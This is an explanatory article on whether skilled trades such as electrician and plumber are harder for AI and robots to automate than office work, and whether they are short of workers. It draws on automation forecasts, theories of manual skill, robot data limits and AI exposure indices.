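# Why skilled trades may be harder to automate than office work, and whether they are short of workers

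## What counts as a skilled trade, automation and a labour shortage

Skilled trades are manual occupations that need long practical training but usually no degree, such as electrician, plumber, welder, machinist and vehicle technician. People in the United States now often claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over office work well before it takes over the trades, and that the trades are already short of workers.

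People often claim both that skilled trades are harder to automate than office work and that they are short of workers. In Axios' *Blue-collar revenge*, the television host Mike Rowe argues that AI threatens the jobs of programmers but not those of welders, plumbers and electricians, and the same article reports a labour shortage in many of those trades. Fore (2026), in *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*, also includes both claims. Tim Chadwick, who leads data centre operations for Google in Ohio and Indiana, wrote of hundreds of thousands of open trade jobs. Mary Barra, the chief executive of General Motors, called the trades "maybe a little more AI-proof than some others". Ford's chief executive has also complained of a lack of mechanics.

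Evidence that skilled trades are hard to automate is not evidence that they are short of workers, or vice versa. Even if no robot could rewire an old house, employers in a town might still find all the electricians they want at the going rate. Employers may also be short of workers for a job that a machine will be doing in five years, in which case the shortage is a poor reason to begin a four-year apprenticeship.

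Automation and labour shortages affect each other in practice. An employer who cannot find workers has more reason to buy machines. The AI boom also creates work for electricians, who wire the data centres, though Axios says this demand may fade once companies need fewer new data centres.

### Which jobs are skilled trades

Blue-collar work is much broader than the skilled trades, and much of the evidence about "manual work" concerns jobs outside the trades, on assembly lines, in warehouses and in driving. A robot that can move boxes around a warehouse may be no use for installing a boiler.

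Britain's Office for National Statistics sorts jobs into four skill levels by how long a person needs to become fully competent. Skilled trades are on the third level, one below the professions, because they need a substantial period of training, often at work. Machine operatives and drivers are on the second level, with clerks and shop staff, and cleaners and hotel porters are on the first. The international classification of occupations, which the WHO reproduces, separates the same groups by what they do. Craft workers put up and maintain buildings, form metal, set machine tools and repair machinery, while operators run and monitor machines.

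American statistics have no single category for skilled trades, so one has to look in three places. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives these figures for May 2025, out of 155.5 million US employees in all:

- Construction and extraction (which includes mining and drilling) had 6.4 million. Among them were 757,220 electricians, 670,090 carpenters and 465,840 plumbers and pipefitters, but also 1.1 million construction labourers.
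- Installation, maintenance and repair had 6.1 million, including 704,640 car technicians and 409,670 heating and cooling mechanics.
- Production had 8.6 million, and most of these jobs are not trades. Welders and machinists together made up about one in twelve, and assemblers and fabricators outnumbered them by more than two to one.

Transport and material moving, which includes drivers and warehouse workers, had another 13.7 million, more than construction and repair combined. So a study of "manual workers" that pools all four groups mostly covers people outside the trades. The counts also leave out the self-employed, which makes them too low for the building trades, where many people work for themselves.

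### Tasks, jobs and automation

*The UK Standard Skills Classification* defines a task as a job-related activity that calls on one or more skills, and a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs. An electrician's tasks, for example, include pricing the work, reading the drawings, pulling cable, fitting the board, testing the circuits and sending the bill.

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a person used to do. Assistance means that the person still does the task, but faster or better. A program that writes and sends price quotes by itself automates a task. A program that lists likely causes of a fault assists the electrician, who still has to find the right one.

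Automating a task is different from automating a job, and the share of tasks a machine can do does not determine whether employment falls. In a hypothetical firm, ten electricians each work 40 hours a week and spend four of those hours on quotations and bills. If software takes over all the paperwork, it automates a tenth of the job and none of the wiring. The firm's 360 weekly hours of site work then need only nine electricians. One person may lose a job if customers want no more wiring than before, but if faster quotations bring in more customers, the firm keeps all ten and perhaps hires an eleventh.

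Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, set a stricter test. They counted an occupation as automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it. But they allowed for employers simplifying a task first, which matters a lot for the building trades. They expected prefabrication to move construction work into factories, where conditions vary less. A trade could lose work this way without anyone building a robot as capable as the tradesperson.

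### Openings and shortages

The usual evidence for a shortage is a large number of unfilled jobs. In the United States that number comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly official survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a position as a job opening if it meets three conditions on the last business day of the month:

1. The position exists and there is work for someone to do in it.
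2. The job could start within 30 days, whether or not the employer finds a suitable candidate by then.
3. The employer is actively recruiting from outside the establishment.

This definition does not include the wage on offer. A labour shortage, by contrast, exists when employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. *Shortages of Machinists* (1982), published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' journal, *Monthly Labor Review*, used much the same definition, and the Bureau cautions that vacancies alone do not mean a shortage exists.

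In a hypothetical town, as the hourly wage for electricians rises, employers want to hire fewer of them and more people are willing to do the work.

| Hourly wage | Electricians employers want | Electricians willing to work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| $32 | 116 | 106 | 10 |
| $34 | 112 | 112 | 0 |

The town is short of 20 electricians at a wage of $30. Raising the wage to $34 ends the shortage, partly because some employers drop projects that are no longer profitable.

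Even at $34, there will still be job openings. If five electricians retire or change employer each month and each takes a month to replace, the survey will find about five openings at the end of every month, even in a town with no shortage. A contractor who still offers $30 may also advertise all year without filling the job. To the contractor this will look like a shortage, although electricians are available at the market rate of $34.

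The count can also be too low, because an employer who wants to hire but has given up advertising and turns work away has no opening under the third condition. JOLTS also sorts openings by industry, not occupation, so an opening at a building firm may be for a bookkeeper.

Training an electrician takes years, but the example so far assumes that new ones appear as soon as the wage rises. If the town has 100 electricians and can get no more for now, the wage has to reach $40 before employers want only 100, assuming each extra dollar still cuts demand by two. The wage can fall back towards $34 as trainees qualify. If employers hold it at $30 in the meantime, they remain 20 electricians short. In this sense, a trade can have a real shortage that higher pay will not quickly cure.

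According to *Shortages of Machinists*, employers would be expected to respond to such a lag by hiring trained workers away from each other, which pushes up wages. They would also run overtime to meet their schedules and use less skilled people, and they may raise trainees' pay to draw more people into training. A shortage should therefore show up in pay, which makes wages an obvious check on employers' complaints. But no single number is enough to identify a shortage, and Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, recommended combining labour market data with background knowledge of the occupation and anecdotal evidence. The US unemployment rate had by then fallen to 4.5 percent, its lowest since 1969.

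### How expectations reversed

The idea that the trades are the safe choice is fairly new. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of computerisation within "perhaps a decade or two". Their first wave included both routine clerical and routine manual work, covering most transport and logistics workers, the bulk of office and administrative support, and production workers.

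They first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Then they took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, the US government's database of the tasks and abilities that occupations require. Three of the ratings measured finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces, and the other six measured creativity and dealing with people. Finally, they fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk.

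| Manual occupation | Probability | Office occupation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.15 | Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 0.35 | Software developers (applications) | 0.042 |
| Car technicians | 0.59 | Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Carpenters | 0.72 | Historians | 0.44 |
| Bus, truck and diesel mechanics | 0.73 | Accountants and auditors | 0.94 |
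| Roofers | 0.90 | Paralegals | 0.94 |
| Welders | 0.94 | General office clerks | 0.96 |

In 2013, the risk of automation appeared to vary between trades. It looked fairly low for electricians and very high for roofers, but lower for writers and software developers than for any of the trades.

The ranking of occupations changed after 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) reached the public. Axios reports a ranking by Microsoft researchers in which the 40 most vulnerable occupations, including translators and historians, are almost all office work and employ about 11 million people. The 40 least vulnerable, including roofers and dredge operators, are nearly all manual and employ around 5.5 million. Frey and Osborne had given dredge operators a 0.92 probability of automation.

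Some of this reversal arises because the two rankings assessed different technologies. The Microsoft ranking concerns language models, which can't do physical work, so manual jobs were bound to score low. The 2013 estimates covered every kind of computer-controlled equipment, including robots. A roofer's low score in the Microsoft ranking is therefore no evidence about how much roofing robots will be able to do. But expectations have changed, in line with Moravec's paradox, an older observation in robotics that what people find easy is often hard for machines. The change is narrower than people tend to remember, because the 2013 forecast already placed paralegals and office clerks among the jobs most at risk. The jobs that changed rank were those of writers, programmers and other office workers whose creativity was supposed to protect them.

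It is a little early to judge Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates, since two decades from then runs to 2033. They were estimating what technology could do, and they said outright that they were not forecasting changes in the mix of jobs. But they did suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-probability jobs going first, and on that reading the estimates for manual jobs look poor. In May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US employers still had 135,490 roofers, 416,210 welders and 2.1 million drivers of heavy trucks, whose job had been given a 0.79 probability of automation. We can't tell from these figures whether the occupations grew or shrank after 2013, but they do rule out anything like wholesale replacement.

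The method had weaknesses that were visible at the time. Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, believing this reduced the risk of bias. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* objects that this only selects jobs on which people agree, and they may all be wrong in the same way. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters as not automatable, for example, but the model gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. They partly answered the objection by treating their labels as noisy and intending the model to correct mistakes. However, the model's accuracy score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, measured only how well it reproduced those same labels, because there were no outcomes to test it against.

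The estimates for the trades rested on even less evidence. The researchers had labelled plumbers as not automatable and sheet metal workers as automatable. They had not labelled electricians, carpenters or roofers, so the 0.90 for roofers was an extrapolation from judgments about other occupations.

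## Theories of why manual skill is hard to automate

Any forecast like Frey and Osborne's depends on an idea of what makes a task hard for a machine. People who expect the trades to hold out longer than office work mostly rely on four arguments, which concern evolution, knowledge that workers cannot put into words, a shortage of data for training robots, and the way errors build up over a long job. An opposing argument is that an AI able to do all office work would soon learn to do manual work as well.

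### Moravec's paradox and evolution

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec (1984) suggested an evolutionary explanation in *Robots That Rove*. Animals have been evolving senses and muscle control for about a billion years, while people have done really abstract thinking for only a few thousand. On this view, the brain is very efficient at seeing and moving, but so inefficient at arithmetic that an ordinary computer easily beats it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about chess, arguing that people are bad at it and that playing it much better than they do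 isn't computationally hard.

Moravec concluded that robots were clumsy because computers were about a million times too slow. Computers were getting a thousand times faster per dollar every decade, so he expected robots to have fair movement and perception in less than ten years and to match people in about twenty. That did not happen, although computers did eventually reach the speed he thought was needed. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain has about the same raw processing power as one H100, a chip that AI companies buy in large numbers. Robots must therefore lack something other than speed.

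Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that it is better methods of learning. The argument has four premises:

1. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the information in the human genome at about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less. So the genome can't store the settings of a working brain. It can only specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts.
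2. People therefore have to learn most skills within their lifetimes. The best AI models already use at least as much computation as a brain does by the age of 30, and far more data. Where people still do better, their brains must be using better algorithms.
3. Evolution improved those algorithms most for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and grasping. Communication is old too, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Advanced reasoning is too recent.
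4. People end up with nearly equal ability at skills that evolution has worked on for a long time. They judge how hard a skill is by how far the best performers exceed the average, so these skills look easy.

Erdil concludes that AI will first take over tasks that are recent in evolutionary terms and for which there is plenty of data. These include the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that doesn't need skilled hands, and much of the senior management work that people can do remotely. Erdil expects the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but they don't belong in this group because their work doesn't require complex perception or movement.

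The first premise is solid. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 megabytes rather than 400, but the margin is wide enough that this doesn't matter. The third premise is much weaker, because nobody has measured how far evolution has optimised grasping. Part of Erdil's evidence is that AI systems still perform poorly at such tasks, which is what the argument is meant to explain. Erdil describes the whole picture as speculative.

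The argument also applies to only part of a tradesperson's work. Finding a fault in a building's wiring is about as recent in evolutionary terms as programming, and people differ a lot in how well they do it. By Erdil's reasoning, AI should learn to diagnose the fault fairly early, while a person still has to crawl under the floor and fix it. Cleaners also crawl and grip, using the same evolutionarily old abilities. If Erdil is right, manual work in general is hard to automate, and a tradesperson's four years of training add little further protection against automation.

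### Whether the paradox is true

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI. In his view, AI researchers pay attention to only two kinds of task. They study tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as playing football, because people's success proves that the task is possible. They also study tasks that people find hard and machines do well, such as searching the web, because automating these makes people much more productive. He says they ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, like noughts and crosses, or hard for both, like predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

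Suppose that, of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people, and 100 are easy only for machines. Whether a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines, because half of the tasks people find easy are hard for machines, and so are half of the tasks people find hard. But if researchers find the first two groups uninteresting and ignore them, the paradox holds for all 200 remaining tasks.

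Narayanan also notes that computer vision used to be cited as an example of the paradox. Then, around 2012, object recognition improved dramatically thanks to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before Moravec's book appeared, and were mainly waiting for the right chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so Narayanan thinks people who count on robotics staying hard are taking "false comfort".

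Narayanan suspects that reasoning can't be separated from the older skills it depends on, and that tasks are easier to automate when the rules are fixed and feedback is fast and accurate. Plumbing lacks the fixed rules and quick feedback of chess, since every house is different and a bad joint may take months to leak. On this view, trade work is hard to automate for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution and that also apply to some office work.

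The critique is convincing against the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against the claim about jobs, because that claim concerns the tasks employers pay for, whether or not researchers find them interesting. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored the 19,000 tasks in O\*NET and found construction and maintenance among the least exposed. But Schaal had language models rate each task on factors taken from Erdil's theory and did not measure whether AI could do the task, so the index applies the theory without testing it.

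*CogToM* (2026) comes closer to testing the paradox. It tested language models on questions about what other people perceive, think and feel. On most kinds of question, the models' accuracy roughly matched the share of questions on which two human experts agreed, so questions that were clear to people tended to be easy for the models, which is the opposite of the paradox. On some kinds, though, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and the models averaged only 30% to 80%. Among these, the models did worst on perception questions. Agreement between two experts is a rough measure of how easy a question is for people, and none of the questions involved moving anything.

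Erdil's version can at least be tested. It would be wrong about the order of automation if robots took over most of a mechanic's manual work while companies still needed people to write software. Even if the order is right, the evolutionary explanation could be wrong, because a shortage of robot data would produce the same order.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A plumber can feel when a fitting is tight enough, but may be unable to explain how hard to turn the spanner. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, and they call knowledge that is hard to put into words tacit knowledge.

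Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built a theory of computerisation on a related idea. They argued that computers replace workers in mental and manual tasks that follow explicit rules, and help workers with non-routine problem solving and complex communication. "Routine" in this sense doesn't mean dull. Cleaning hotel rooms may be dull, but guests leave each room in a different mess, and nobody can write rules for all of them. These examples show how the division cuts across the trades:

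| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Adding up invoices | Persuading a client |
| Manual | Welding the same seam on every car body | Welding a cracked pipe in a basement |

One argument is that computers can't fit a boiler in an old house because they can only do tasks whose rules somebody can write down, and nobody can write down the rules for that job. For decades this matched what happened in factories, where robots welded car bodies and people did the jobs that varied.

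Machine learning undermined the first premise. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the change in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Programs that turned speech into text used to rely on explicit models of phonemes, the units of sound in a language. Engineers got much better results when they dropped those models and let a system learn from recordings paired with the correct text. Image recognition improved in the same way when researchers stopped defining lines, shapes and shading by hand. Given enough labelled photographs of cats, a system can learn to recognize a cat without anyone explaining what one looks like.

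Economists who built on the routine-task model gave driving a truck through city traffic as an example of manual work that demands adaptability. But self-driving cars and trucks are now on the road, as Narayanan notes, although Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

Tacit knowledge doesn't set the trades apart from office work, which also depends on it. A manager who senses that a deal is about to collapse uses tacit knowledge, much as a plumber does when using a spanner. In Schaal's study, language models rated higher-paid occupations as needing more of it, and Schaal suggests that this is why AI seems to harm junior office workers more than senior ones.

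Whether a model can learn a plumber's skill now depends mainly on whether anyone has recorded enough examples of it, and much less on whether the plumber can explain it. Polanyi's argument would be as convincing as it once was if models failed at a trade task even after training on plentiful recordings of everything the worker saw, felt and did.

### The shortage of robot data

To train robots, developers need video matched with the commands that moved the robots' motors, and the internet doesn't contain that. People usually make it by steering a robot by remote control through a task, such as folding a towel, repeatedly. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest robot dataset of this kind reported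 by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had worked for just under a year to make it. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't expect it to take 100,000 years to collect as much data for robots as chatbots have learned from. That estimate assumes that the rate of collection stays the same. A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots recording around the clock would collect 10,000 years of data every year and close the gap in ten years. The estimate also assumes that robots need as much data as chatbots. People learn from far less, and developers can adapt a model already trained on text and images to control robots, which makes it a robot foundation model. On the other hand, repetitive recordings, such as 10,000 of the same towel, are less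 useful than their total length suggests.

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more data. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but Goldberg says it is unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on friction, tiny deformations and exactly where the surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Simulation could become more reliable, since building a better simulator mostly takes programming and physics, and AI may be able to help with both.

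Robots might also learn from video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, roughly a third of Goldberg's gap, and much of it shows people using their hands. But it is very hard to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture, and Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. Even so, Brooks reports that by September 2025 Figure and Tesla were both planning to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people doing everyday tasks.

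Brooks thinks that video of manual work records the wrong thing because it leaves out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In one of the films Brooks cites, from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Video would capture her movements in both cases but not what she felt.

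Brooks adds that machine learning's earlier successes depended on more than large amounts of data. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs, and camera makers had done something similar for images. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back. Some laboratories have begun working on it, for instance with a glove that lets a person control a robot hand fitted with touch sensors. Brooks still expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

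The match experiment can also support the opposite conclusion, because the woman did light the match. People who use split-hook prostheses, which provide almost no sense of touch, farm, weld and work in construction. Machines can also avoid some of the need for touch. For example, a powered screwdriver can detect when a screw is tight by measuring its own torque. Touch probably matters most where the worker can't see, such as when starting a nut behind an engine.

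Brooks is wrong if robots trained mainly on video learn to do that kind of work, but if they improve only as touch sensors do, the companies have spent their money on the wrong data.

Goldberg prefers to put robots to work and record what they do. Parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data over four years from more than 100 million packages. The company used what it learned from sorting to train its machines to stack. Waymo's taxis gather data similarly. At both companies, people step in when a machine gets stuck, and engineers combine learned models with conventional programming to make the machines reliable enough to sell.

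This approach works if a path of similar tasks leads from the first job to the one you want. Stacking parcels is similar to sorting them, but repairing a gearbox is very different from both. A robot also has to be useful in a trade before anyone will pay for it to gather data there. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automated tasks produce data that help to automate others. Even when machines eventually do every task in the model, the share left to people shrinks as a power law in time, so each halving takes longer than the one before.

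### Errors over a long job

Suppose replacing a water heater takes 20 steps and every one has to go right. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete about 36% of jobs (0.95^20). At 99% per step, it will complete about 82%. To complete 99% of jobs, it needs to succeed at 99.95% of steps.

Robotics researchers met this problem early. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that Moravec worked on, crossed a room in about twenty one-metre moves, stopping for about 15 minutes before each one to locate obstacles. Moravec explains that every step had to be accurate for the journey to succeed.

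The calculation assumes that the robot never notices a mistake. If it can notice one, undo it and try again, the results are very different:

| Success at each step | No second attempts | Robot catches half its failures and retries once | Robot catches every failure and retries once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

A robot that is right 95% of the time and catches all its mistakes does better than one that is right 99% of the time and catches half of them, as long as it can fix the mistakes it catches by trying again. That works for a badly seated washer, but not for a hole drilled through a hidden pipe.

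Differences between sites also change the result. Suppose half of all houses are modern and tidy, and the robot manages 99.9% of steps there but only 90.1% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but the robot now completes about 55% of jobs overall, because it finishes 98% of those in the easy houses and 12% in the hard ones. A contractor who can tell the houses apart in advance would send the robot to the easy ones and a person to the hard ones. So varied sites may well protect workers who repair old buildings while doing little for those who work on new ones.

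Moravec made a similar distinction between robot arms on an assembly line, which face nearly identical conditions each time, and robots that move around. Specialized grippers are worthwhile for the arms, but not for mobile robots, which have to handle whatever they find.

Economists know the multiplication of errors from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. Kremer named the theory after the part that failed in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because of one. Each worker has a quality *q*, the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is

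*k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is capital, α is how strongly output responds to capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, a firm with good workers loses the most from a bad one. One of Kremer's examples is a construction firm, which needs bricklayers whose skill matches that of its carpenters, electricians and plumbers.

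Suppose a job has 20 steps and is worth $10,000 if they all succeed and nothing if any step fails, and that people do each step correctly 99.9% of the time. Handing one step to a robot that is right 95% of the time lowers the job's expected value by about $480, so the robot is worth using only if it saves more than that on the step. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can catch a mistake before more work goes into a faulty item. A mistake near the end then wastes the most work, so the best workers do the last stages. By that logic, builders would try robots first on early steps such as marking out, before the expensive materials go in.

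In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea beyond manual work to AI in general, with a data scientist as their example. An AI can fetch the data, analyse them and draft a report, leaving a person to check only the report. Each step added to this chain makes success less likely but needs no extra checking. The researchers found that AI use does cluster in neighbouring steps, and that AI does less of the work where the steps it is good at are scattered. They had to use a language model to put the O\*NET tasks in order, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had documented.

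An electrician's computer tasks are scattered in this way, with the quotation before the wiring, the test certificate after it and the bill at the end. That would limit how much of the job AI could take over at once. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can earn more under partial automation, because they spend the time saved on the tasks that machines can't do, and those tasks become more valuable.

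Errors therefore protect the trades more than office work only to the extent that they are harder to check and correct. An office worker can read a draft and ask for another one, while an electrician may have to open up a wall to find or fix a mistake. This advantage could also disappear suddenly. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, improvements in AI may have little effect for a while and then make it worthwhile to automate a long chain of steps all at once, so slow progress today is weak evidence of slow progress later. The main sign of progress to watch is how often robots finish whole jobs in unfamiliar buildings without help. High scores on single steps are weak evidence of that ability unless the robots are also getting better at noticing their mistakes.

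### Whether general AI would solve robotics

Some writers on AI think that an AI with general intelligence would quickly gain manual skill. They point out that people already fly drones, operate cranes and perform surgery by remote control, and that a beginner can often handle the controls passably within hours. They argue that an AI that could do every remote job would need to reason about space, predict how objects move and keep learning, so it could learn to control robots as people do. It would also be a competent engineer, so it could design better robots where the existing ones fell short.

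Some evidence supports this. People have steered humanoid robots by remote control through household tasks such as loading a dishwasher, which shows that the robots' bodies are capable of more than their software achieves. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, although a body would make it easier. The AI could also change the work to suit the machine. It could have more of a building's wiring and piping assembled in factories, as Frey and Osborne expected, or design fittings that robots can join easily.

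The argument is weak in its use of the word "every", because an AI could do most office work, including nearly everything in accounts or software, without controlling anything in real time. Erdil's forecast is about AI of that kind, so it can be right even if a later, more general system masters plumbing. Large models are also too slow to guide a hand from moment to moment, so they need a separate, faster controller, and training it runs into the same shortage of data.

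Even people who make this argument tend to put installation, maintenance and repair among the last jobs to be automated. They are least confident that robots will be able to thread stiff cable or work by feel inside old equipment. They disagree with Brooks mostly about timing. They think robots could follow within a few years of such an AI, whereas Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. Narayanan points out that a breakthrough would still take a long time to spread, just as factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity.

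Researchers could test the central claim, that manual skill comes with general ability, by giving successive general models a robot that none of them has controlled before. If each new model needs less practice than the last, without extra robot data in its training, the claim is right. If the models get better at office work but improve with the robot only after someone records more physical work, Goldberg and Brooks are right about what is missing.

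## Scores of how far AI and robotics reach each occupation

The theories predict that AI will take over most office work before most manual work, but they don't show whether plumbing is harder to automate than roofing, or accounting than clerical work. Economists try to compare occupations using exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work a technology could affect. A high score isn't a forecast of job loss, and many scores don't separate the tasks a machine would take over from the tasks it would help a person do.

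### How researchers build a score

Most of these scores start from O\*NET, which lists each occupation's tasks and rates how much the occupation needs each of 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity or written comprehension. Researchers can score how far a technology reaches each task or each ability, then average the results for each occupation.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored each occupation's exposure to AI based on the abilities it requires. They asked people how closely each AI application on an existing list related to each ability, and gave more weight to the abilities an occupation relies on most. Their 2021 index covered 774 occupations, and they later published a version for language models.

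Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks instead, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. People and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, both rated the tasks, with similar results. For a hypothetical plumber with four tasks, writing quotations might score 1, working out a parts list 0.5, and fitting pipes and repairing pipes 0 each. The simple average is 0.375, which seems high for someone who may spend nine-tenths of the week on pipes. Some later researchers therefore weight tasks by working time.

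O\*NET describes the average member of an occupation. It has one entry for electricians, whether they wire new warehouses or repair the wiring in old farmhouses, although a robot's chances of finishing the job would be very different in the two places. O\*NET does record how often a job involves cramped spaces, but a score based only on abilities leaves that out.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released in August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five outside measures to sort occupations into four levels of relative exposure. The news site TechInformed describes three of the measures as theoretical and two as based on how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that plumbers come near the bottom of several AI exposure rankings. Some of these rankings reuse each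 other's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

### Which tasks people already use AI for

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if it is feasible for a language model by Eloundou's scores and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks where it helps a person get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

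Suppose a car technician spends 5% of the week on estimates that Claude writes alone, 10% on looking up faults with Claude's help, and the rest working on cars. If both uses are common enough in the data to count, the occupation scores 5% plus half of 10%, or 10%.

People use language models for far less work than is feasible. Eloundou's scores imply that the models could help with 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry clerks had 67%. About 30% of US workers, including motorcycle mechanics and cooks, were in occupations with zero observed exposure. The website Man of Many gives 18% for construction and 22% for installation and repair. These figures appear to come from the theoretical part of Anthropic's chart. If so, even the feasible share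 is small in the trades.

A score of zero means that an occupation's tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's records to count. The records also leave out questions that mechanics ask other chatbots. Observed exposure is useful evidence that office work is changing more slowly than the technology would allow. For the trades, it mostly confirms that language models don't do physical work.

### A score for robots

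Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, applied Felten's method to robots. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They used a language model to extract a list of robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. It has 16 entries, including grasping, moving over ground, sensing touch and force, and reasoning about tasks.
2. They had another language model rate how closely each capability relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. That makes 832 pairs. The model rated each pair 20 times, five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist. They averaged the ratings and divided by four to get a number between 0 and 1.
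3. For each ability *a*, they added up the 16 numbers to get its relatedness to robotics, *R*ₐ, which can range from 0 to 16.
4. For each of 774 occupations, they averaged *R*ₐ over the abilities, weighting each one by its importance to the occupation (*I*ₐ, from 1 to 5) and the level the occupation requires (*L*ₐ, from 0 to 7).

The formula for an occupation's raw score is

Σ [*R*ₐ × (*I*ₐ/5) × (*L*ₐ/7)] ÷ Σ [(*I*ₐ/5) × (*L*ₐ/7)]

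where both sums run over all the abilities. The table below works through it for an electrician and an accountant with only three abilities each. The values of *R*ₐ are the real ones, but the importance and level ratings are invented for illustration. Dividing by 5 and 7 has no effect here, because it changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the weights are simply importance times level.

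| Ability | *R*ₐ | Electrician's weight | Accountant's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | 7.00 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Deductive reasoning | 5.75 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Written comprehension | 1.06 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Raw score | | 190.5 ÷ 37 = 5.1 | 116.0 ÷ 33 = 3.5 |

The electrician scores higher, as expected. But most of the accountant's score comes from deductive reasoning, which the index counts as a robot capability because robots also need to reason. The index rates deductive reasoning as more closely related to robotics than finger dexterity, which has an *R*ₐ of 4.51.

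Finally, Sartor and colleagues standardised the scores, so that 0 is the average and +1 is one standard deviation above it. Pile-driver operators scored highest. The top 20 also included heavy truck drivers, crane operators and dredge operators, who were among the least exposed to language models in the Microsoft ranking. Most of the top 20 occupations involve driving or operating machines, and none are electricians, plumbers, welders, machinists or vehicle technicians. Telemarketers and university teachers of the humanities were at the bottom.

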